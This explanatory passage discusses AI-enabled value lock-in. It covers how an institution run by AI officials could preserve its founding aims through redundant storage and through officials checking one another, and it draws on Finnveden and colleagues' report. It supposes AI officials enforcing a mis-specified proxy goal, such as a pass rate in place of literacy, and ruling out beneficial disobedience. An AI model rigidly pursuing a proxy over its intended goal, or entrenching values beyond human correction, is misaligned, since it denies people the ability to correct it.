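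To keep pursuing the same values, an institution would need to preserve a record of them, carry them out competently, and prevent anyone from disrupting the arrangement. It could preserve the record by storing copies on nine separate computers and restoring the majority version of each digit once a year. If each computer has a one in a thousand chance per year of corrupting any given digit, and the computers fail independently, the chance that a digit changes permanently in a given year is about one in eight trillion.

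No human constitution has been this stable, because each generation of officials interprets the text in its own way. AI officials could all start from the same aims and check one another for departures. This would prevent corruption, but it would also prevent the kind of disobedience that saved lives when provincial officials defied orders during the Great Leap famine. If the founders had written down the pass rate as the goal when they meant literacy, the officials would report it as a fault when a teacher abandoned the set passage.

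The argument is about what would be technically possible, so it gives no probability that anyone will build such an institution. *Weak point in most important century*, which predates the 2022 report, calls the discussion of lock-in in its author's own series of essays on AI "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied a detailed one, but preserving a text is easier than applying it. After a million years, "literacy" might no longer refer to anything people did, and the officials would have to decide what the founders would have wanted. If they could do that sensibly, they might also be able to recognise some of the founders' mistakes.

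An institution could also use this stability to protect a procedure for changing its aims, such as a vote every twenty years that its AI officials had to obey. That would let later generations correct the founders, but only if the founders were willing to allow it.
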